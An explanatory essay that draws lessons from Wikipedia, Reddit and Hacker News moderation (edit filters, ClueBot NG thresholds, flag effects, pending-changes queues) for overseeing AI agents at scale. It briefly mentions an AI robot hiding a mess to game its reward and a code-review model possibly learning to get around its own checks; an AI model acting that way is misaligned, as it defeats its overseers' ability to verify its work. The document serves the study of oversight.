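# What volunteer and community moderation teaches about overseeing AI at scale

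## Moderation, oversight and the shortage of human attention

Moderation is the rules, tools and people that an online community uses to guide what members contribute and to remove what breaks the rules. Wikipedia, an encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit, has depended on it since 2001, the discussion site Reddit since 2005, and the technology news forum Hacker News since 2007. All three receive far more contributions than their moderators can read. People who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands or editing pages, now have a similar problem. AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let limited human judgment supervise AI output that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. Moderators have dealt with too much output for two decades, and researchers have recorded a good deal about how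 they cope and where they fail.

*Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that Wikipedia averaged 5.7 edits a second in 2024, or roughly 490,000 a day. Approved bots made nearly 40% of those edits. Spending one minute on each of the others would take a person about 5,000 hours for a single day's edits. Reddit's members wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments between July and December 2025, or about 12 million a day, according to ailewu's *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, a post from the company's safety policy team.

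Recruiting more moderators does not close the gap. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) collects the reasons from earlier research. As a community grows, volunteer teams struggle to identify, train and absorb new members, and on average they become less likely to add any. A company can hire staff instead, but this is expensive and the work is sometimes traumatic.

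In software, the gap opened later and very quickly. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, while the ability to verify that software has not kept pace. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also found that, in the open-source AI projects they examined, code output rose while human review comments per line fell, and that code from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line still. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so this is indirect evidence of less thorough review.

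### Basic terms

A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, written or unwritten. Moderators enforce norms in several ways, of which deletion is the most visible. TeBlunthuis and colleagues divide the work into reviewing activity, limiting the damage from bad conduct and sanctioning the people responsible. On Wikipedia, ordinary editors do most of this work by checking and undoing one another's changes.

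Removing a contribution can also teach its author to do better. In the studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues review, Wikipedia editors did better work after others undid their edits, and Reddit users whose comments moderators removed were less likely to break norms again. But sanctions also drive newcomers away, especially when nobody explains them. A community that wrongly sanctions a well-meaning beginner can therefore lose all the work that person would have gone on to do.

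A flag is a mark, made by a user or a program, that an item may break the rules and needs attention. Flags from users cost a site little, but users leave much misconduct unflagged, and organised groups sometimes flag their opponents in bulk. Large sites have added programs because they can score every item. Triage means sorting items by likely harm so that scarce reviewers see the worst first. Escalation means passing a case from a cheaper reviewer to a more careful or more authoritative one. Sites usually combine the two. On Wikipedia, a program called ClueBot NG removes the clearest vandalism on its own, and people deal with the doubtful edits.

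### Where the term scalable oversight comes from

Scalable oversight began as a problem of limited human time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has that long for every training example. So they use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot that learns from that signal alone may do well by hiding the mess. The paper proposes using a limited "oversight budget" more efficiently by combining a few slow judgments with many quick ones and learning when the quick ones are reliable. One suggested experiment is to show a learning system its reward on a random 10% of its attempts and see whether it still learns nearly as fast.

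They also considered having a person approve risky actions in advance, but saw that this would run into the same limit. An agent might take too many actions, or act too fast, for a person to check them all, so it would have to judge well which ones to ask about.

By 2022 the emphasis had shifted to the difficulty of the tasks being supervised. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Its experiments used tasks that a language model did better than ordinary participants but worse than experts would. Participants, who knew the model was unreliable, questioned it by chat and then chose answers to specialised exam questions or to questions about a long story they had no time to read. They scored about 10 percentage points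 higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. Each task had only five participants, and the analysis left out one from each group who had outperformed the model unaided. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a later, less encouraging meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Both senses of the term remain in use. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), attributes the problem both to the expense of frequent human evaluation and to the complexity of what people have to evaluate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) considers only systems more capable than their evaluators. *The Oversight Game* (2025) starts with the same problem, then examines when costly oversight is worth applying and how much of it to apply. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) mentions both agents that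 act faster than a person can review and agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about code review at OpenAI, Trębacz (2025) says that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to that volume. If they are right that volume becomes a problem first, research on online moderation is the closest substitute, but a major limitation is that it deals mostly with human authors.

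Official guidance has begun to assume that people will see only part of what agents do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, with lighter requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Asking for approval more often has a drawback, because people scrutinise requests less when most are harmless, a decline called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current ways of building and deploying agents actively weaken the people meant to oversee them.

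### Who contributes, who enforces and who pays

Volunteers write Wikipedia. More than 600,000 accounts across all languages make at least one edit in a typical 30 days, according to Seets and colleagues, but far fewer people edit regularly. Wikipedia's statistics page counted about 37,000 people with more than five edits to the English edition in a month of 2026. Any editor may revert a change by restoring an earlier version of the page. The English edition also has a little over 800 administrators, volunteers approved by other editors, who can delete pages, protect them from editing and block users. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the servers. It took in $208 million in fiscal 2025, most of it donations, according to The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia editors produce. The foundation seldom rules on content itself. In 2024 it received 664 requests to alter or remove material,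 excluding copyright complaints, and granted four, according to EFF's *The Internet Still Works* (2026).

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, where anyone with an account may post unless the community restricts it. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q4 2023)*, filed in California, describes two layers of enforcement. The company applies one content policy to the whole site, and each subreddit's moderators write and enforce further rules. Those moderators are users and receive no salary from Reddit. Advertisers, who want to reach the site's 130.3 million daily users, paid Reddit $847 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*), out of a total revenue of $895 million (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*).

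Hacker News is a single forum with one front page. Its users submit links, comment and vote, and those with enough standing can also flag posts. A very small paid staff has authority over the whole site. Y Combinator, which invests in young technology companies, owns the forum and pays for it. It sells no display advertising there, though companies it has funded may post job openings.

### The arithmetic of flags

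On each of these sites, flags decide much of what a moderator ever looks at. How much labour a filter saves, and how much harm it lets through, depends on a few quantities. The base rate is the share of all items that are bad before any filtering. The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of bad items that the filter detects. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly marks as bad. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be right, and it follows from the other three:

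precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

In an invented example, a company's AI agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A filter catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
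| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the filter's 5,795 flags are right, a precision of about 14%, because harmless actions are so numerous that the half a percent flagged by mistake far outnumber all the harmful ones. The same filter's precision would be about 62% if 1 action in 100 were harmful, under 2% if 1 in 10,000 were, and over 99% on a test set in which half the items were harmful. A precision figure is therefore a poor guide to a filter's performance in daily use unless the test had a realistic base rate.

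Even at 14%, reviewing only the flags saves a great deal of time. At a minute each, the flags take about 97 hours to review, which is a day's work for a dozen people. Reading everything would take about 16,700 hours, or a day's work for more than 2,000 people.

The drawback is that no one sees 200 of the harmful actions. They are also hard to find afterwards, since they make up about 1 in 5,000 of the unflagged actions, and a reviewer sampling those at random would take about 83 hours, on average, to find one. Without such sampling, or complaints from the people harmed, the company would not know that its catch rate was 80%. It could make the filter more sensitive. If this raised the catch rate to 95% and the false positive rate to 5%, reviewers would face 50,900 flags a day, about 45,000 more than before, to stop 150 more harmful actions.

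Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss could do. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the written counterpart of Trębacz's talk, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach with OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to code) a day. They accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. They consider a comment worth making when the expected benefit of a correct warning exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false one. That reasoning supports their choice for ordinary bugs, but when a single miss could be catastrophic, the benefit of a correct warning is so large that many false alarms are worth accepting.

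All these figures are based on the generous assumption that a person who looks at a flag decides correctly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw the work of coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. If reviewers in the invented case approved one in five of the harmful actions they saw, the system would stop 640 of the 1,000.

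### Questions for every case

The sites and the AI systems differ in many details, and the same five questions help in comparing them.

- What draws attention to an item? It may be a user's flag, a program's score, a random sample or the author's reputation. Moderators who rely on reputation tend to watch newcomers too closely and miss similar conduct by established members, which TeBlunthuis and colleagues discuss under the name "overprofiling".
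- Who decides? The decision may rest with a program, any passing user, an appointed volunteer or an employee, and these differ in how much time they have and in how much they know about the subject.
- What does an error cost? Wrongly removing a good contribution and wrongly passing a bad one are separate costs, and they often fall on different people.
- Can the act be undone? An editor can restore a vandalised Wikipedia page in seconds, although some readers will already have seen it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollback may be impossible when an agent's actions are consequential and irreversible. For such actions a check has to come before the act if it is to prevent the harm.
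- Who checks the checkers? The technology site Slashdot let its users rate moderators' decisions, and it gave no further moderating privileges to people whose decisions other members disputed. At OpenAI the same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks.

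## Wikipedia's vandalism patrol

An edit to Wikipedia usually takes effect as soon as its author saves it, so most checking happens afterwards. The English edition checks edits in several layers. Filters compare each edit with a set of rules before the page changes, and a bot then scores it within seconds. Volunteers patrol the stream of new edits with special software, other editors watch the pages they care about, and readers correct some of what the others miss. People who keep causing damage get warnings and eventually a block. Volunteers can reserve the automatic layers for clear cases, even if those layers then miss a good deal of vandalism, because a later layer will probably catch it.

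Wikipedia's editors use "vandalism" only for deliberate damage. A program or a person in a hurry can easily confuse vandalism with a clumsy or mistaken edit by someone who means well.

### Edit filters

Suppose somebody replaces the opening of an article about a politician with a line of abuse. Before saving the change, the site's software first applies an edit filter, which is a hand-written rule. The rule may combine the account's age, the amount of text removed and particular words or phrases. When an edit matches, the filter can log it, warn the editor or block the save.

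Blocking an edit before it is saved stops the damage before any reader sees it. But a rejected edit never enters the page's history, where other editors might notice that the filter was wrong. Wikipedia's guidance, quoted in the research notes *Wichtige Fragen*, is therefore to run a new filter in log-only mode first, except in urgent cases, and to check a good number of the logged edits before letting the filter warn or stop anyone. A filter with more than a very small percentage of false positives should usually not reject edits. The trial run lets volunteers measure the filter's errors on real traffic, with its real base rate, without warning or blocking any contributors.

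Filters work best against repeated abuse, such as one person pasting the same phrase into many articles. Wikipedia has also tried holding edits to some pages until an experienced editor approves them. On other pages, an edit goes live unless a filter stops it.

### ClueBot NG

The next layer is ClueBot NG, a bot that volunteers have run on the English edition since 2010. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) traces bots of this type to 2006, when vandals were inserting the name of the cartoon character Squidward across the encyclopedia. An administrator called Tawker wrote a program that matched simple patterns in the text and undid their edits.

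ClueBot NG relies on labelled examples instead. According to Wikipedia's ClueBot NG page, volunteers mark past edits as vandalism or as constructive, and the program counts how often each word appears in the text that each kind of edit adds. A word that vandals add far more often than other editors do raises an edit's score, and a word that vandals seldom use lowers it. A neural network then combines this word score with other measurements of the edit into a single number between 0 and 1, and the bot reverts the edit if that number exceeds a threshold. The other measurements help because a swear word may belong in an article, such as in a quotation, and because some vandalism contains no suspicious words.

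The operators set that threshold by first deciding what false positive rate they will tolerate. They then use labelled edits held out of training to calculate the threshold that keeps false positives at or below that rate. The resulting catch rate, according to the documentation, is about 40% of vandalism at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 55% at 0.25%. The operators once used the 0.25% setting and later moved to 0.1%.

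They could instead have chosen the threshold with the highest overall accuracy, at which the bot classifies over 90% of edits correctly. But a missed insult and a wrongly reverted contribution lower accuracy equally. High accuracy is also easy to achieve when vandalism is rare. If fewer than one edit in ten is vandalism, a program that never reverted anything would also be over 90% accurate.

An invented example shows what the operators gave up and what they gained. Of 100,000 edits, 3,000 are vandalism.

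| False positive rate | Vandal edits reverted | Vandal edits missed | Good edits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 1,800 | 97 |
| 0.25% | 1,650 | 1,350 | about 243 |

At the strict setting, the bot wrongly reverts one good edit for every 12 vandal edits it removes. Loosening the setting removes another 450 vandal edits but also about 146 more good ones, or about one for every three. People will find most of the vandalism that the bot misses, so a miss mainly delays its removal, but a beginner who is wrongly reverted may never come back. This reasoning would be weaker for the classifier that screens actions in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, because no crowd of editors is ready to undo a harmful command.

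Other rules stop the bot from reverting some edits that score above the threshold. It leaves alone users on a list of trusted accounts and people who have made many edits and received few warnings. It also normally reverts the same person on the same page only once a day, so a newcomer whose good edit was reverted can restore it without anyone's permission, though a vandal can do the same. ClueBot NG's message to the person who made the edit explains how to report a mistake, and volunteers review the reports. Any administrator can switch the bot off by editing a particular wiki page.

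In 2012, Halfaker and colleagues reported that ClueBot NG was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, with a median delay of five seconds. Its daily reverts have gradually declined since then. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, one participant wondered whether people were making better edits or whether filters and page protection were stopping more bad edits before they reached the bot. According to the same discussion, other editors undid about 16% of the bot's reverts at the beginning and about 8% by June 2023, which gives a rough indication of how often it made mistakes.

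That 8% is compatible with a false positive rate of 0.1%, because it is a share of the bot's reverts, not of all good edits. In the invented example above, the false positive rate is 0.1%, but 97 of the bot's 1,297 reverts (about 7.5%) are wrong. The 8% is approximate, since editors sometimes restore bad edits or overlook good ones that the bot removed.

The distinction matters when people compare bots. Automoderator, a newer tool that reverts edits automatically, has an estimated false positive rate of about 1%, according to a test plan on Wikimedia Phabricator. The plan proposed approximating the rate for existing bots by counting the reverts that another editor later undid. By that measure, ClueBot NG's rate would be 8%, not 0.1%.

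### Patrollers, watchlists and readers

If the bot catches only 40% of vandalism, people have to find the rest. Some volunteers patrol the recent changes page, which lists edits from the whole encyclopedia as they come in. Several programs make this faster. Huggle, according to Wikipedia's page on cleaning up vandalism, sorts edits by how likely they are to be vandalism and lets a patroller revert one with a click. Because it is so fast, the English edition restricts it to people with the rollback permission. Twinkle adds buttons to the ordinary website, including one that lets an editor remove all of somebody's latest changes to an article and send a prewritten warning.

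Other editors keep watchlists, which show them every change to pages they have chosen. They tend to know the subject, so they may notice a wrong date that a patroller spending a few seconds on each edit would miss. Readers are the last check, and anyone who spots an error can usually correct it immediately. But watchers and readers choose pages that interest them, so a plausible falsehood on an obscure page may survive for years.

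ClueBot NG stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated these outages as natural experiments to see how well people could replace the bot. While it was down, damaging edits took almost twice as long to revert. Editors reverted a smaller proportion of edits during the outages, but they eventually went back and undid the damage.

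The bot's main contribution in 2011 was speed. Without it, Wikipedia ended up in much the same state, but readers saw damage for longer and volunteers did work the bot had been doing. The study could not measure vandalism that nobody noticed. Volunteers may also be able to handle extra work for a few weeks but not for years. The English edition had more than twice as many administrators then as it does now, so an outage today might be worse.

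### How a flag changes a decision

Patrollers who do not use Huggle can get help from flags on the recent changes page. The fairness study by TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the effects of these flags in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine learning system called ORES scored each edit from 0 to 1 by how likely it was to be damaging, and a feature called RCFilters turned the scores into coloured flags. Yellow meant "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". The yellow flags appeared only for people who had turned them on.

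Editors revert flagged edits more often than others, but flagged edits are also worse to begin with, so this difference alone would not show that the flags have any effect. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of an arbitrary cutoff. Suppose that edits receive a flag above a score of 0.60. Edits that score 0.599 and 0.601 are almost equally likely to be damaging, but only the second has a flag. If the share of edits that people revert jumps at exactly 0.60, the flag is the likely cause.

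The researchers used only edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold and fitted this model:

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a(s − c) + b(s − c)F + τF + w

Here P is the probability of a revert, s the edit's score and c the threshold. F is 1 for a flagged edit and 0 otherwise, and w allows for each language edition's usual revert rate. The terms with a and b let reverts become more common as scores rise, at different rates below and above the threshold. τ is the sudden jump at the threshold. For the "maybe damaging" flag it was 1.23, so the flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.4. The percentages below are the model's estimates for the English edition, with 95% intervals.

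| Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

By these estimates, a "maybe damaging" flag tripled an edit's chance of being undone and a "likely damaging" flag nearly doubled it, though the edits themselves did not really differ. In some editions, bots also automatically reverted edits at the highest threshold, so the researchers trust the result for that threshold less.

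The jumps may occur because flags draw moderators' attention to damage they would otherwise have missed, or because flags persuade them to revert edits they would have accepted on their own judgment. The design cannot separate these explanations directly, but if moderators were simply obeying the flags, third editors should undo their reverts more often. For edits by unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone this way fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% to 2.81%. That slightly favours the attention explanation, although a third editor who sees the same flag may also defer to it.

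#### Mixed effects on fairness

The study's main question was whether flags make moderators fairer to people they tend to distrust. Unregistered editors are one such group. Editors without a user page, Wikipedia's equivalent of a profile, may be another, because a missing page suggests a beginner. These are the average chances of a revert just below and just above the thresholds:

| Threshold | Editors | Without the flag | With the flag |
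|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, an unregistered editor was two or three times as likely to have an edit undone as a registered editor whose edit had a similar score. With a flag, the difference was much smaller, mostly because moderators began to catch registered editors too. The gap shrank even though ORES overestimated how damaging unregistered editors' work was. A biased program can therefore make outcomes less biased if the people using it were more biased without it.

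The pattern was the opposite for user pages. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the gap between editors with and without one grew from under 2 percentage points to more than 10. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest, but could not confirm, that moderators may not have been especially suspicious of people without user pages to begin with. The flags would then have had little human bias to correct and would only have added the program's own. At the "very likely damaging" threshold, flags also affected unregistered editors slightly more than registered ones.

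Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, repeated much of the analysis on 4 million edits from 17 of the editions. They also found that flags led to more reverts, but the jumps were far smaller. Even the "very likely" flag raised the chance of a revert by only about 3 percentage points. The difference is hard to explain because both studies looked at the same feature in 2019 and 2020 and used the same narrow band of scores. Placing some edits on the wrong side of a threshold would make a jump look smaller, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues took care to match every edit with the threshold in force at the time, but this may not explain the gap. It is safer to conclude that flags increase reverts than to rely on any particular figure for how much.

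Wang and Zhu also found that the flags' effects varied with the size of the Wikipedia edition. In small editions, the most inclusive flag raised the chance of a revert by about 2.4 percentage points. In large ones it had almost no effect, and moderators responded mainly to the "very likely" flag. They suggest that large communities concentrate on removing the worst vandalism quickly, while small ones try to remove anything harmful. The inclusive flag also mattered most on articles with few active editors. It made no detectable difference on articles where many people were already working, presumably because they would have checked the edit anyway. Its effect on fairness varied too, as it narrowed the gap between registered and unregistered editors in small editions, widened it in medium-sized ones and had no clear effect in large ones.

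Developers have since worked on flags from a newer model called RevertRisk. An analysis on Wikimedia Phabricator, using edits from 2024 and 2025, was meant to find the threshold for each edition that would give a false positive rate of 15%. That is 150 times the rate that ClueBot NG's operators accept. A much higher rate is reasonable for a flag, since a person still makes the decision. But if flags influence patrollers about as much as TeBlunthuis and colleagues estimated, flagging 15% of good edits would make many of them more likely to be reverted. TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether designers should use thresholds at all, because edits just above a threshold get far more scrutiny than nearly identical edits just below it. They prefer a ranked list like Huggle's, in which patrollers start with the worst edits.

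### Warnings and blocks

After reverting vandalism, a patroller normally leaves the author a warning, and the warnings become sterner if the damage continues. Eventually someone reports the account to the administrators, who can block it from editing for a few hours, longer or indefinitely, though the person can still read Wikipedia.

A block protects articles while it lasts, but its long-term effect depends on what the user does afterwards. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, studied Wikipedia users whose temporary blocks had run out. Some followed the rules from then on, some broke them again and some left. The researchers linked these outcomes partly to whether users thought their block was fair. Administrators who have time to explain a block may therefore get better results, although users who were already willing to reform may also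 be more likely to accept a block as fair.

### The loss of newcomers

The number of active editors on the English edition grew from hundreds in 2001 to a peak of 56,400 in March 2007, then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues argued that the quality controls Wikipedia had built to cope with its growth were driving away people it needed.

One objection was that newcomers had got worse, so more rejections would mean the controls were working. To test this, the researchers randomly sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. They and some volunteer Wikipedians read each person's first session of edits without knowing the date, and judged whether the person was trying to help. The share who seemed to be trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, but then stayed fairly steady.

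Afterwards, the share of these well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% in the first half of 2006 to 18.2% in the first half of 2007. Over the same period, the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover. In a statistical model of 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, those reverted in their first session had about 40% lower odds of staying, after adjusting for how much they had edited and when they joined.

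Those first reverts are unlikely to explain the whole decline. About 12 in every 100 well-meaning newcomers now had an edit reverted when they would not have a year earlier. If a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed, and the reverts drove all of that quarter away, the survival rate would have fallen by about 3 percentage points. It fell by about 14. Deleted articles, unfriendly messages and later reverts may account for some of the difference. In the model, survival also declines over the years for reasons that none of its other measures capture.

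The researchers suspected that automated tools made rejection worse. Patrollers were not yet using these tools to revert well-meaning newcomers in 2006, but by 2010 the tools accounted for 40% of the reverts these newcomers received. In the model, a revert by tool is associated with a much greater loss of newcomers than a revert by hand, but this estimate is very imprecise. It is compatible with anything from almost no extra effect to losing nearly everyone affected.

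The evidence that fast tools cut off discussion is clearer. Wikipedia's usual advice after a revert is to discuss the disagreement on the article's talk page. When newcomers did so, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Those who had used Twinkle replied 53% of the time on average, and those who had used Huggle only 7%. Another 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion with a bot, but none of the major bots could answer. Automation itself was probably not the obstacle, since Twinkle users also worked with software and replied about as often as people working by hand. Huggle immediately shows the patroller the next suspicious edit, which leaves little reason to return to the last one. Its users may also have been dealing with more obvious vandals, who deserved less of a reply.

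Newcomers who disliked the rules had little chance of changing them. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies and guidelines in 2005. In 2011 there were only 16 proposals. The researchers also found that newer editors were more likely than established ones to have their changes to existing rules undone.

#### Replies and remedies

Another possible explanation is that Wikipedia was running out of easy work. Halfaker and colleagues replied that editors had rated only 0.36% of articles "good", so plenty of work remained. This only partly answers the objection, because improving a mediocre article is harder than starting a missing one and may suit fewer beginners.

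Community Data Science Blog's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018) describes how TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill later tested whether the pattern was peculiar to Wikipedia by repeating most of the analysis on 769 wikis hosted by a company called Wikia. On average these also grew, levelled off and declined. As they aged, their editors reverted more newcomers, and fewer newcomers stayed. The wikis went through these stages in different years, so the rise of Facebook or smartphones is an unlikely common cause. The study therefore supports the link between rejection and departure. But the Wikia wikis had too few bots and automated tools for the researchers to test their effects. Automation may have made Wikipedia's losses worse, but a community can evidently decline in this way without much of it.

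Hill has since found similar side effects elsewhere, according to *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* (Joseph, 2025). The manager of one fan site was proud of new measures against unwanted content. Hill's team found that these had stopped more than 70% of the bad material but had also reduced good contributions by 20 to 40%, a drop that no one in the community had noticed. Moderators can see the vandalism they stop but not the people who give up on contributing. Hill now accepts that successful sites need some barriers and is looking for filters that lose fewer good contributions.

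Wikipedia has tried to make up for harsh first encounters by being more welcoming, with modest success. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reviews the attempts. Personal welcome messages from groups of editors with a shared interest slowed the usual drop in newcomers' activity, while generic invitations made it worse. Newcomers invited to the Teahouse, a forum for beginners' questions, were more likely to continue editing. When researchers randomly varied the warnings newcomers got after their edits were reverted, the best wording depended on why the person had joined. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) tested a page that suggests tasks and explains how Wikipedia works, in a controlled experiment on 27 non-English editions. The gains were modest and depended on the newcomers' circumstances.

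### Twenty million blocks

Administrators record nearly all their actions in a public log, so researchers can study how their work has changed. Ryan McGrady of the University of Massachusetts Amherst analysed every block on the English edition over two decades, about 20 million, for *The block log* (2025). He described the results for a wider audience in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026). That headline is slightly misleading, because under Wikipedia's banning policy a ban is a formal prohibition, usually imposed by the community or its Arbitration Committee, while a block is the technical measure that prevents someone from editing.

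Many of the 20 million blocks also don't correspond to an offender, because administrators use bots to block proxies, services that hide where a user is connecting from, before anyone misuses them. This practice has sharply increased the number of blocks in recent years, and one of the bots has made more blocks than any other account in the site's history. It probably prevents a good deal of abuse, but it also shuts out some innocent people who use proxies for privacy.

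McGrady then excluded the proxy blocks to see how administrators treat people. Vandalism was the reason for most blocks in the early years but for only about a quarter now. Blocks for advertising and for running several accounts to manipulate content have become more common. Administrators also block people for longer. They increasingly give general reasons such as "disruption", which can cover almost anything unhelpful, partly because choosing a standard reason from a menu is quicker than writing an explanation. McGrady, a longtime Wikipedia volunteer, also sees the shift to general reasons as what one would expect from overworked people. Vague reasons save administrators time but are least informative to newcomers who do not yet know the rules. It is unclear from the log whether blocks are longer because administrators are tired or because offenders are more determined.

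The workload has grown faster than the workforce. The English edition has had about 40,000 regular contributors since 2010, while its articles have increased from 1 million in 2006 to more than 7 million. It had almost 1,800 administrators in 2011 and now has slightly more than 800, not all of them active. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), a study of 284 language editions, found that the number of administrators had held steady or grown since 2018 in more than half of them. But it had fallen in roughly two-thirds of the highly active editions, where there is most to review.

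Fewer potential replacements are also arriving. The Signpost reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while edits rose by 37%. Some of that decline may be unrelated to moderation, since people who get answers from search engines and chatbots have less reason to visit the site.

For many years, the most active 10% of Wikipedia administrators made about 80% of the blocks, according to Techdirt. In 2024 their share dropped to 37%, largely because one prolific administrator changed what they were doing.

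## Wikipedia's trials of review before publication

In May 2008 the German edition of Wikipedia adopted Flagged Revisions, a restriction milder than a block. Anyone can still edit, but most readers do not see edits by new and unregistered users until a trusted user approves them. Wikipedia normally publishes edits immediately, and bots and patrollers look for damage afterward.

According to The Signpost's *Sighted revisions introduced on the German Wikipedia* (2008), many supporters wanted an alternative to barring new and unregistered users from heavily vandalised articles, such as the one on George W. Bush, because this also kept out people who wanted to help.

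Suppose an unregistered reader corrects a date. The software saves the correction and shows it to logged-in users, while everyone else still sees the last approved version. A reviewer compares the two versions and approves the edit, reverts it, or improves it and approves the result. Edits by trusted users go live immediately, unless an earlier edit to the same page is still awaiting review.

### Who may approve edits

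German Wikipedia's software grants trusted status automatically. Governance Across Borders' *Sighted versions in Wikipedia* (2013) distinguishes passive reviewers, whose own edits need no approval, from active reviewers, who can also approve other people's. The threshold for trusted status is 300 edits and 30 comments explaining them, according to Tran, Champion and colleagues' *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022). By June 2024, 22,025 people could approve edits on German Wikipedia, according to its *Page review statistics* (2024).

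The English edition uses a narrower form called Pending Changes, which administrators switch on for individual pages. They also appoint reviewers from volunteers who apply, have a track record and know the basic policies. According to Wikipedia's guideline on reviewing pending changes, there were 8,201 such reviewers in February 2026, not counting administrators, who have reviewing rights automatically. Reviewers quickly check for vandalism, libel, threats, obvious copyright violations and breaches of the policy on living people, but they do not vouch for an edit's accuracy.

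### How the queue grows

Held edits wait in a queue, and each one can delay later edits to the same page. Even a trusted user's edit has to wait if the page already has an unapproved change, because the new edit builds on text that nobody has checked. The page then has two versions, one for readers and a newer one for editors.

Tran, Take and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, collected waiting times from 11 editions. These are six of them, with the longer waits converted to days:

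| Edition | Median wait | Slowest 5% waited at least |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Polish | 2 hours | 43 hours |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Albanian | 2 days | 173 days |
| Russian | 14 days | 31 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 170 days |

Much depends on how many people review. When Tran, Champion and colleagues wrote, the German edition had 19,994 reviewers and the Russian edition 2,422.

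Even when a queue is well staffed, some edits wait for days. In June 2024, reviewers on German Wikipedia dealt with half of the edits by logged-out users within 29 minutes, but the average wait was almost 27 hours. Pages still in the queue had been waiting nearly 13 days on average. In early 2026, about 6,000 pages were waiting for review, according to a bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator.

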